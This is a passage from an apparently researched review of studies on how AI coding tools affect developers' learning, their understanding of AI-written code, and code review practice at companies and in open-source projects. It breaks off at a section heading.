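| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 |
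| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33%. These averages are not enough to conclude that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations.

The trial cannot show that the way people used AI caused their scores, because they chose how to use it. Someone who already understands asynchronous programming can ask a precise question about a concept, while someone who is lost pastes in each error message and asks for a fix. Differences in prior understanding would then explain both how people used AI and how they scored. The iterative debuggers were the slowest as well as the lowest-scoring, as one would expect if they were struggling from the start.

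Comparing the first three patterns with the other group's average of 67% also makes them look too good. If the people who followed those patterns were mostly the more able half of the AI group, they should be compared with the more able half of the other group, who must have averaged more than 67%.

The most suggestive contrast is between delegation, in which people let the AI write the code, and generation followed by comprehension, in which they then asked questions about it. The two people who asked questions averaged 86% and the four who delegated averaged 39%, but these groups are small. To find out whether the questions made the difference, researchers would have to tell a random half of the delegators to ask such questions.

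### Experienced developers, new to one tool

Of the study's 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had less than four years' experience. Most (38) had already used asyncio, a better-known Python library for the same kind of programming as Trio. The participants were novices only at Trio, although the paper is concerned with novice workers and people often describe the study as one of mostly junior engineers.

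The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so long experience does not seem to protect a developer who lets AI handle an unfamiliar tool. The trial included only four juniors, too few to support any conclusion about them. Using AI might harm juniors' learning more, because they have less general debugging skill, or it might harm it less, if they would otherwise be stuck.

The setting may have exaggerated the effect. Participants earned the same fee whether or not they learned anything, and they were told to hurry. A developer whose job depended on Trio would have more reason to understand it, though deadlines at work also discourage taking the time to learn. Participants took the quiz immediately after the task, so it did not measure what they remembered a week later, let alone how skills develop over the months or years it takes a junior developer to become senior.

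Experiments that use a chatbot probably understate the effect of current tools. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people don't even have to write detailed questions. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found that students understood their own code less well when an agent had edited it than when a chatbot had given them only general snippets.

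### Students tested again after two days

An experiment from September 2026 provides some of the missing evidence on memory. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave computer science students at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney 30 minutes to do three short exercises in the language C. The students were beginners, mostly in or just past their first programming course. One group could use ChatGPT-4.5, and the other could use Google search with its AI features turned off. Afterwards the students answered ten open questions about the exercises without seeing their code, then answered the same questions again 48 hours later. Three markers who did not know which group each student was in scored the answers. The analysis covered 55 students.

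| Measure | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the exercises | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the exercises | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |

The ChatGPT group wrote better code than the web search group but remembered less about it. The gap in recall was present at the end of the session and hardly changed over two days, so the ChatGPT students seem to have taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. Immediately after the session, 85% of the web search group could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group.

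The two groups also spent different amounts of time with the material. On the hardest exercise, the web search group worked nearly twice as long, and three students with ChatGPT finished in under a minute. Bergh and Vassar acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of thinking harder from that of spending longer. Shen and Tamkin's trial offers a little evidence that time alone does not explain the difference, because its AI group learned less even though both groups took about the same total time.

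The quiz is a more serious weakness. Some questions covered general programming concepts, but others covered particular details of the solutions, which a student can forget without becoming worse at writing or judging code. The result is better evidence about students' memory of their work than about their programming skill. It also doesn't distinguish between different ways of using ChatGPT. About half of the ChatGPT group pasted in the exercise and accepted the answer, while the rest wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. One student tried to use it as a tutor, asking for hints instead of solutions, but the conversation became repetitive and the student never finished the second exercise.

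Stokel-Walker (2026) reported these results in October in *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*. The "UNSW study" mentioned in the press is the 48-hour experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

Stokel-Walker also describes how Adrian Harwood, who heads research software engineering at the University of Manchester, is responding. He never asks juniors to do a project alone, senior engineers review their pull requests, and part of the juniors' training is in "how to police the tool". Neither experiment tested an arrangement like this or compared AI with human help, even though a junior who gets the answer from a colleague also misses the chance to find the error alone.

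### Studies that found no loss

Other studies have found no harm to learning. In one of the earliest, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) gave an AI code generator to some of 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. According to *It's Complicated* (2026), the tool improved the learners' code during practice, and the groups did not differ significantly in overall correctness on tests without it, either immediately or a week later. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes a more recent comparison of three groups of students, who worked without AI, with a general-purpose model, or with Iris, an AI tutor that gives advice without revealing the solution. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercise and felt less frustrated, but they did not learn more or understand the material better. The Iris group's lack of an advantage suggests that hints do not protect learning as well as people hope.

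*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, pooling ten studies with 1,069 participants. It measures the effect as g, which is nearly the same as d, except that here a positive number means the AI group did better. The average effect on exam results was 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47, so the studies together show no clear benefit or loss.

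That average mixes two kinds of exam. In three studies, the AI group could use AI in the exam, and the estimated effect was large (0.76). In the seven studies that barred AI from the exam, the estimate was −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. Only the second figure measures what people can do without AI. Its interval rules out a large average loss across studies like these, but not a moderate one.

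Shen and Tamkin's result would be about −0.74 on this scale, well outside that interval. The interval describes the average effect, and individual studies differ a great deal, so the results conflict less than they appear to. Given the variation Maier and colleagues estimate across all ten studies, true effects anywhere from about −0.9 to 1.1 would be unsurprising. The settings also differ. Most of the pooled studies took place in university or school courses, some of which lasted more than ten weeks. A student who lets AI do an exercise can still learn the material from a lecture or while revising for the exam. The participants in the Trio trial had only one hour with the library and no reason to go back to it.

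The course studies may also have missed real losses. Six of the ten did not assign students at random, and many did not check who used AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check. If 35% of a comparison group used AI and learned as little as the AI group, a true gap of 0.74 would shrink to about 0.5.

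None of these studies followed learners for years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closest, using the 2018 to 2025 records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. It looked for a pattern of practice that suggested AI use. Ordinary users who showed the pattern more strongly improved more slowly, but this was not true of users on the rosters of two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, those whose practice shifted further towards the pattern did better without AI. The paper's interpretation is that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that contests which ban AI select the second group. But the evidence is observational, and people may turn to AI because their progress has stalled.

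Together, the experiments suggest only that people who get working code from an AI in a single session tend to know less about it afterward, and that the average loss over a whole course is small or absent.

### Losing a skill one already has

All of these experiments concern people learning something new, so they bear on never-skilling rather than deskilling. The participants in the Trio trial had no skill with Trio to lose, although Scientific American presents the trial as evidence of deskilling. A test of deskilling would have to measure what experienced programmers can do unaided before and after a long period of using AI. There is some evidence that people in other occupations lose skills to automation. The Scientific American article also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. When they lost access to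 it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

The best-known field evidence on AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had an AI system for spotting adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth, on some days but not on others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after. The study did not use random assignment, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes such evidence as a signal that needs further testing. A Norwegian trial, reported by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through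 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It found no significant change in unaided detection once the AI was gone. However, the trial counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided work was measured, so the drop may be a temporary lapse in attention that ends when the AI is removed. Spotting a growth on a screen is a quick visual task, and debugging skills may fade at a different rate.

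## Experiments on understanding and checking AI-written code

A developer who is good at debugging can still miss a mistake in code she doesn't know. When a person wrote the code, reviewers could question the author, who had thought through the problem while writing. When AI writes it, perhaps nobody has done that thinking. Several experiments have tested how well people understand code that AI wrote for them, and one counted the faults they found in it.

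### Hunting for planted faults

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, university staff and professional developers search programs for mutations. A mutation is a small deliberate change that makes working code behave wrongly. Suppose the online shop takes $10 off every order of $100 or more:

```
if (total >= 100) {
    total = total - 10;
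}
```

Changing ">=" to ">" is a mutation. The program still runs and gives the right price for almost every order, but a customer who spends exactly $100 loses the discount. Changing the minus sign to a plus is a much more obvious mutation. To find either, a person has to know what the code should do and notice that it does something else, so how many mutations people find, and how quickly, measures how well they understand the code.

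Each participant received three short Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice for different types of customer. They wrote the code for one task themselves, used an AI chat for another, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. The chat ran Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model. Both of a participant's programs had to pass the researchers' tests, so they worked before anyone tampered with them.

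The researchers then planted four mutations in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made program for the third task. Participants searched for the mutations without AI or any other help, and had not known beforehand that they would have to do this.

| Measure | Self-written code | AI-assisted code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
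| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Marked places that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People missed 11.5% of the faults in code they had written, 20% in code they had produced with AI, and a third in code they had not seen before. The times per fault come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks and limits the influence of a few very slow searches. The plain averages are higher, at 37.1 seconds for people's own code, 60.4 for code produced with AI and 108.5 for unseen code.

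People spent an estimated 22% less time per fault on code they had written themselves than on AI-assisted code, but the saving could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 38%. The advantage of AI-assisted code over unseen code is much clearer, with an estimated saving of 52% and a plausible range of about 40% to 62%. Writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them together evidently teaches people something about the code, though less than writing it themselves does.

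The larger gap has much more to do with unfamiliarity than with AI. The unseen code was AI-generated for two of the tasks and came from an open-source library for the third, but in every case the participant had never worked on it. A reviewer who opens a colleague's pull request is in the same position, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

AI cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to 14 and a half, while the search for faults took only 30 seconds longer. The drawback was that people missed faults, and fixing a missed fault in real software can take far longer than the ten minutes AI saved.

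### Skill, checking and memory

Participants rated their own coding ability from 1 to 5, and each extra point went with 37% less time spent finding each fault. Among people who gave themselves the same rating, each additional year of professional experience went with about 5% more time. Someone who rates herself no higher than a newcomer after ten years may be a weak programmer for her experience, so this doesn't show that experience makes people worse at finding faults. It does suggest that a company can't judge who will be a good checker from length of service alone.

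Screen recordings show that participants didn't use the time they saved to check the AI's code more thoroughly. The researchers counted 27 cases of running the supplied tests on AI-assisted code and 25 on self-written code. The counts for running the program itself were 25 and 26. Ten people said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described their approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Participants had less reason to be careful than developers at work, because they knew the researchers would test the code and hand it back if it failed.

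How people used the chat may also matter. In an unplanned analysis by Oertel and colleagues, participants found faults more slowly if more of their final code came straight from the model, and if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. Five participants thought their own mistakes while programming had shown them where to look for faults later. This fits Shen and Tamkin's explanation that people learn less with AI because they run into fewer errors.

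Participants said they had found 59% of the mutations they caught in self-written code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in AI-assisted code. Someone who remembers typing ">=" can spot a ">" without thinking about discounts. But remembering the original doesn't help find a mistake the author made in the first place, because she remembers writing the faulty line. The 88.5% for self-written code therefore probably overstates how well people find their own mistakes, and the true advantage of having written the code may be smaller than the experiment suggests.

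### Better programs, less understanding

People who use a chat tool have to copy its code into their project and fit it together, whereas an agent does this for them. Balepur and colleagues compared the two in a July 2026 experiment in which 54 computer science students built a web page for a game like tic-tac-toe. The game has a five-by-five board, each player places two symbols per turn, and a full row or column wins. A randomly chosen half of the students had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

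The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered twelve questions about their own program without being able to look at it, apart from the snippets that some questions quoted. An AI model wrote the questions to fit each student's code, and the researchers checked samples of them. There were four kinds:

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
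| Which of these functions and page elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged over the four kinds, the agent users scored about 67% and the chatbot users about 84%. The most striking result is in the second row, where a student who guessed would get 50%. Many of the agent users could hardly recognise their own program. But a developer can recognise a bug without remembering which of two equivalent versions she has, so this matters less than it seems.

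The questions in the last row are closest to what a reviewer does, and the groups scored almost equally on them. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understand how the page behaves but not the code behind it. Scores of about 75% left room for improvement, so the second explanation is plausible. If it is right, using agents may harm people's ability to catch faults less than the overall scores indicate.

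The experiment also shows how an agent can hide differences in skill. All the students took a short quiz on web programming beforehand. Those with higher scores wrote better programs if they used a chatbot, but the scores made no difference to program quality among students who used an agent. Novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. A teacher or manager who saw only the finished programs could not have told which students were able to find a fault in them.

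### Extending the program without the agent

Students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own program: a new way to win by taking all four corners, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone had the restricted chatbot. The agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher than the others, though they should have struggled if understanding matters in practice. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

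Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancel out. In their statistical model, the agent users gained about 18 points because they started from a better program, and lost about 20 because they understood it less well. Another 6 or 7 points in their favour had no identified cause. Starting from a better program helped partly because the scoring automatically failed several of the new requirements if the original program lacked the feature they built on. For example, a student who had never got the turns to work could not get credit for colouring the symbols.

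The result reverses when the analysis controls for initial accuracy, that is, when it compares students whose first programs were equally good. If an agent user and a chatbot user both met 12 of the 15 original requirements, the model predicts that the agent user will do worse on the extension, because she understands her program less.

This second comparison is less trustworthy than the first because the researchers randomly assigned the tools but not the quality of the first program. A student who met 12 requirements by writing the code herself is probably more capable than one who met 12 with an agent, and a twelve-question quiz can correct for only part of that difference. Some of the reversal may therefore reflect the students' ability rather than the tools they used.

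The first comparison fits beginners who could not have built the program alone, because the agent gives them a real head start. The second, if it holds, is closer to the situation of professional developers, who would usually produce a working program either way. An agent saves them time but doesn't give them a much better program to build on.

Students who checked the agent's changes more carefully tended to understand their code better. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who sometimes let changes through without looking, by sending the next prompt, averaged 62%. The careful group also had higher quiz scores to begin with, but a rough analysis that allowed for this gave a result in the same direction. Even the careful group averaged less than the chatbot users, so reading an agent's changes may not fully replace writing code. Students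 also understood shorter programs better. Most recognised that the agent left them with a weaker grasp of their code, but they still preferred it.

### Joining an existing project

Professional developers mostly change existing code, so building a small game from scratch is not typical of their work. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students an unfamiliar sports application of 3,818 lines and asked them to add one feature without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and a similar feature with it. With Copilot, the students worked faster and their code passed more tests. After each feature, they answered questions about the application, such as which function to check for a certain bug. Copilot did not significantly improve their scores on these questions (p = 0.59), and the students whose performance improved most did not improve significantly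 more in understanding.

The fixed order makes this result hard to interpret. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so by the second round of questions they had spent an extra half hour with the same application and should have known it better. A flat score could therefore hide a loss caused by Copilot. Fatigue could also explain a flat score, since the session had by then lasted well over an hour. With 15 people, the study could detect only large effects.

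Qiao and colleagues did find one strong association: the students who understood more went back to look at code after writing it 4.7 times as often as those who understood less. Checking may have improved their understanding, or they may have checked more because they understood enough to know what to look for.

*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) used the most realistic codebase, a shopping website with 234 front-end files and 13 back-end files. The task imitated a junior developer's first assignment. The 21 students first added user registration, which meant changing at least five files. A random half could use ChatGPT, and the others could use only ordinary web resources. Then everyone added a login feature without any outside help. The researchers tested the students' understanding by having them sketch how the parts of the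 system fit together and answer questions about details of the code.

The study found no major difference in understanding between the two groups. Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hide three kinds of developer. "Self-sufficient" developers understood the system and made the changes themselves. "Understanding-gated" developers worked out what to do but relied on AI to do it. "AI-steered" developers finished quickly with AI, then struggled without it and understood little.

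The description is plausible, and it resembles the split that Shen and Tamkin saw between people who asked for explanations and people who delegated. But it is weak evidence that reliance on AI causes poor understanding. The researchers defined the three types using the same recordings, results and questionnaires they then used to compare them, so the types differ in understanding partly because of how they were defined. Each type also included few students, so the study is better suited to suggesting hypotheses than testing them.

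### How people read code they think AI wrote

Reviewers might make up for weaker understanding by being more suspicious of AI-written code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this by tracking the eyes of 32 software professionals from 20 organisations as each reviewed four short Python files, averaging 77 lines. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated and shown with the prompt supposedly used. People had in fact written all the code before ChatGPT existed, and the same passages were labelled for some reviewers but not for others. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from what the reviewers believed about the code.

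Reviewers looked longer at passages labelled as AI-written. They spent about 5 extra seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 extra seconds, or 60% more, on a more complicated 25-line passage. The label made no clear difference for very short passages. It also did not change how far reviewers' eyes jumped from one point to the next. The researchers treat this distance as a sign of thoroughness, because careful line-by-line reading produces short jumps. They conclude that reviewers spent more time on AI-labelled code but did not read it more closely.

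That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. Looking at a passage for longer may be a form of care, and Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs. Their experiment could have settled this, because they planted faults in all four files, but they chose not to count how many the reviewers found. The study therefore shows that professionals are not indifferent to AI-written code, but not whether their extra attention helps them find faults.

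In interviews, 12 of the 32 reviewers said they looked for different problems in the labelled code. Those who trusted AI expected sound logic and checked the style, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. Fourteen reviewers used the prompt in the label. Some of them compared the code with it to see whether the AI had done what its user asked, which reviewers can't check if they see only the code.

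### Asking AI to explain the code

Another possible remedy is to let AI help with the reading. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (November 2026), White, Rose and colleagues gave 20 computer science students six Java snippets of 30 to 70 lines. For half of the snippets, the students could ask Google's Gemini anything while reading. They then answered four questions on each snippet without AI. They averaged 3.22 out of 4 on the snippets they had read with Gemini and 3.23 on the others.

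Explanations may still be useful despite this result. Students got every question right on about half of the snippets, so AI had little room to help with those. Explanations might well help more in a codebase where the relevant facts are spread over many files.

The researchers also measured mental effort. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder buzzed every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People react more slowly when their minds are busier. Reactions were 11.2% slower with AI, even after the researchers removed the periods when students were typing questions. They were still 6.9% slower during the later quiz, which students took without AI. The students rated the work as equally demanding with and without AI.

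White and colleagues think AI adds a second task because the reader has to judge its explanation while following the code. They suspect that students reacted more slowly in the quiz because they had formed a weaker understanding of the code. But extra effort can also be a sign of deeper engagement, and the equal scores are no reason to prefer the more negative interpretation. About a quarter of the students described a habit of reading the AI's explanation instead of the code, which is more worrying for code review. A reviewer who does this will miss any fault that the explanation leaves out.

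### Handing the code to another developer

Many developers work on code they did not write. They care whether it is easy to work with, and the original author's understanding of it matters to them only if they can ask. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested whether AI assistance affects how easily other developers can work with code. The study had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, people added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new developers, who had to extend them without AI.

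Whether the earlier developer had used AI made no detectable difference to how long the new developers took or to the quality of their code. In the first phase, developers who used an assistant had shown the usual gain in speed, taking a median of 30.7% less time.

This is the best evidence against the idea that AI-assisted code is harder to maintain. The researchers published their plan in advance, and their participants were more numerous and more experienced than those in any other experiment here. Borg works for CodeScene, the company behind the quality score the study used, but the result on time does not depend on that score. The more serious limitation is that the experiment took place in late 2024, when developers mostly used chat and code completion and still put much of the program together themselves. It does not cover code that an agent wrote and nobody read closely.

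The result is also compatible with the fault-finding experiment. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig compared people who had written a program with people who had not, whereas every developer in the second phase of Borg and colleagues' study was new to the code. Together, the studies suggest that AI-assisted code is about as readable as other code, but that developers who use AI miss the knowledge they would have gained by writing the code themselves. If so, the loss will matter most in the first months after a program is written, when its author would normally fix it and answer reviewers' questions. It will matter much less in a ten-year-old codebase whose original authors have left.

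### Small tasks and few professionals

These experiments differ greatly from the situation that worries people, in which a professional reviews an agent's change to a system of millions of lines. Only the eye-tracking study and the maintenance experiment had mainly professional participants, and neither counted the faults participants found. The only study that counted faults used a mixed group, who had to write a single function in each program. The shopping website was large enough for people to get lost in, but its instructions named the main files they would need.

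Larger systems could widen the gap in understanding. Several participants in the fault-finding experiment saw little difference between their two programs but expected a bigger difference in larger tasks. But professionals work on a codebase for months and have many chances to learn what they missed when the AI wrote the code. Better models could widen or narrow the gap. As Oertel and colleagues point out, people will have less to repair and so may learn less about the code. However, people may also find the code easier to follow if it looks more like what they expected.

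The planted faults were also all in the code on the screen, so none of these experiments measured how often people notice an omission, such as a file that an agent should have changed but didn't.

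## What code review records show

Unlike those experiments, records of real code reviews span years and cover whole companies. They show who approved each pull request, when, and with what comments, but not how carefully anyone read the code. They are therefore better evidence of how much checking people have to do than of how well they do it.

### A company that ordered twice the output

The most detailed records come from a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set several hundred engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit the use of AI tools,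 and its codebase grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million.

The average active developer's output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

These totals can't show that AI caused the increase, because much else changed at the company in the same months. Comparing AI users with non-users wouldn't show it either, because early adopters were already far more productive before they used AI. The researchers therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They measured how much each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

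Suppose a developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%, while the output of colleagues who have not started using it rises by 10%. The researchers would attribute the remaining rise, about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 = 1.18), to AI. The design is called "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months. This let the researchers make the comparison at many dates, so a single event such as a reorganisation is unlikely to explain the result.

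The method assumes that without AI, the new users' output would have changed at the same rate as their colleagues'. It had done so before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. But developers chose when to start, and if someone decided to work differently in the same month, the estimated effect of AI would wrongly include any resulting change in output.

On this method, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the gain grew with use. At April 2026 levels of use, AI accounted for a rise of about 46%, well short of the full doubling. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, give average effects of 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. All three methods give positive estimates, though the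 size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. They also worked only about one extra day a month. However, the longer changes may partly reflect wordier code, and the researchers could not measure the value of the added code.

### Who gained, and where

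Starting to use AI raised output by an average of 27% among engineers in the lowest tier and by about 40% among senior, staff and principal engineers. The differences between these tiers could easily be due to chance. Managers' output rose the most, by 86%, probably because many had written little code before. Similar gains in output do not show that juniors learned as much as they would have without AI.

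The age of the code mattered much more. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect. This fits the benchmark results in which agents did worse when they had to infer a codebase's structure and conventions, and METR's finding that AI slowed developers down in mature projects. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

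### Twice the load for each reviewer

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The number of pull requests per reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and the amount of code each reviewer had to read grew even more because the typical pull request was also longer. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI reviewers.

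| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more in total, even though the percentages fell. The number of pull requests tripled, and by a rough calculation the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

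A silent approval may follow a careful reading or none at all, and the records look the same in both cases.

Reviewers gave AI-authored changes at least as much scrutiny as others. After the order, AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments, adjusted for size, than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The company applied the label itself, and the researchers could not see how, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

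Careful review also got slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with written human comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours in 2025 and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall turnaround improved mostly because more changes went through without written human comments.

Other companies show similar strain. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work. Faros compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. It found that when AI use was highest, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and 31% more pull requests were merged without any review. Other things may also have changed between those periods, and Faros has a commercial interest in the subject.

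### Whether more faults got through

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly as human reviews thinned. If reviewers had been catching many serious defects, more defects should have got through, and the company should have had to undo more changes. He and colleagues counted reverts without tracing each one to the change it undid, so this result does not compare AI-written changes with others. But nearly all changes were AI-authored by the end of the study period, so a large rise in obviously broken code should have shown up in the total.

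The number of reverts still rose because developers made so many more changes. The researchers estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

Many teams repair a faulty change with a second one instead of undoing it, so the researchers also checked whether each merged pull request was followed within seven days by a bug fix from the same author in the same repository. Such fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-labelled changes than after others. Taken alone, this would suggest AI-written code needed more repairs.

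But people who use AI heavily open more pull requests of every kind. The researchers therefore made the same comparison for new features, which aren't written to fix defects. Follow-up features were 4.8 points more common after AI-labelled changes, so most of the extra fixes seem to be due to these developers opening more pull requests overall. The researchers estimated the remaining excess of fixes at 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78).

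The comparison is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful increase in faults. Authors opened a bug fix within a week of about 45% of all merged changes, and most of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the earlier change. A rough calculation from the p-value gives a plausible range from 2 percentage points fewer fixes after AI-labelled changes to a little over 2 points more. If escaped defects make up 2% of all changes, a 2-point increase would double them, and this test could have missed it.

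Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests overall. The additional fixes may have repaired old defects that nobody previously had time for, or new ones that AI introduced. Part of the growth may also come from how the researchers sorted pull requests by type. They used the titles, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do.

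Counting reverts and quick fixes would miss many of the faults that worry people most. If an agent's change makes some refunds a cent too small, customers may not notice for months. By then other code may depend on the change, so the team can't simply undo it. If the refund team repairs the fault in its own repository, the repair doesn't count as a quick fix, because it came too late and was written by someone else in a different repository. Agents also make repairs easier to write, so reverts could become rarer even if defects became more common.

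The records are therefore evidence against the claim that less human review quickly lets through many more faults. They provide little evidence about slow or hidden damage, and He and colleagues likewise conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The records also don't show why reverts stayed flat. Automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or people may have saved their comments for the riskiest changes. Or human comments may never have caught many of the defects that lead to reverts.

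### Who reviews agents' changes in open source

Open-source projects' code reviews are public, so changes by agents and changes by people can be compared directly. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a star is a user's bookmark and a rough sign of popularity). Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review.

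That figure reflects the projects more than the agents. Some projects review hardly any code, whoever wrote it. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of the human ones. Subtraction gives about 74% for the agents' pull requests in the remaining repositories.

The difference that remains is in who did the reviewing:

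| Reviewed pull requests in the same repositories | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed only by AI | 58% | 53% |
| Reviewed by both AI and people | 34% | 22% |
| Reviewed only by people | 8% | 25% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests, whether an agent or a person had written the code. But about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human changes. A reviewer can tell an agent to fix a failing check without judging whether its code is right.

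Duma and colleagues counted only written comments, so they classed silent approvals as no review. At the company with the doubling target, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and this rule would have classed those as unreviewed. The study's remaining category of human comments includes remarks as slight as "thanks". The study did not adjust for the size or difficulty of changes or assess whether any review found a defect.

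### Whether reviewers grow less careful

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed individual reviewers to see whether they relax as they get used to agents. It used the same public collection of agents' pull requests from 2025, and covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of them. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share that were approvals rose from 30% to 37%. Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

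In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than human changes in the same repositories (31% versus 38%). By June, they approved agents' changes about 10 points more often, though they had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues see the fall in comments as a sign of habit, arguing that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would keep inspecting their code just as closely. But reviewers also write fewer comments when they find fewer problems, so comments are a poor measure of how closely they inspect. Comments could have fallen because agents' code improved, and all four of the main agents received updates that year. Approvals followed each reviewer's own experience more closely than the date, which is evidence against better code as the explanation, but developers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. The study didn't measure the code's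 quality, so it can't distinguish complacency from justified trust.

### The load on experienced reviewers

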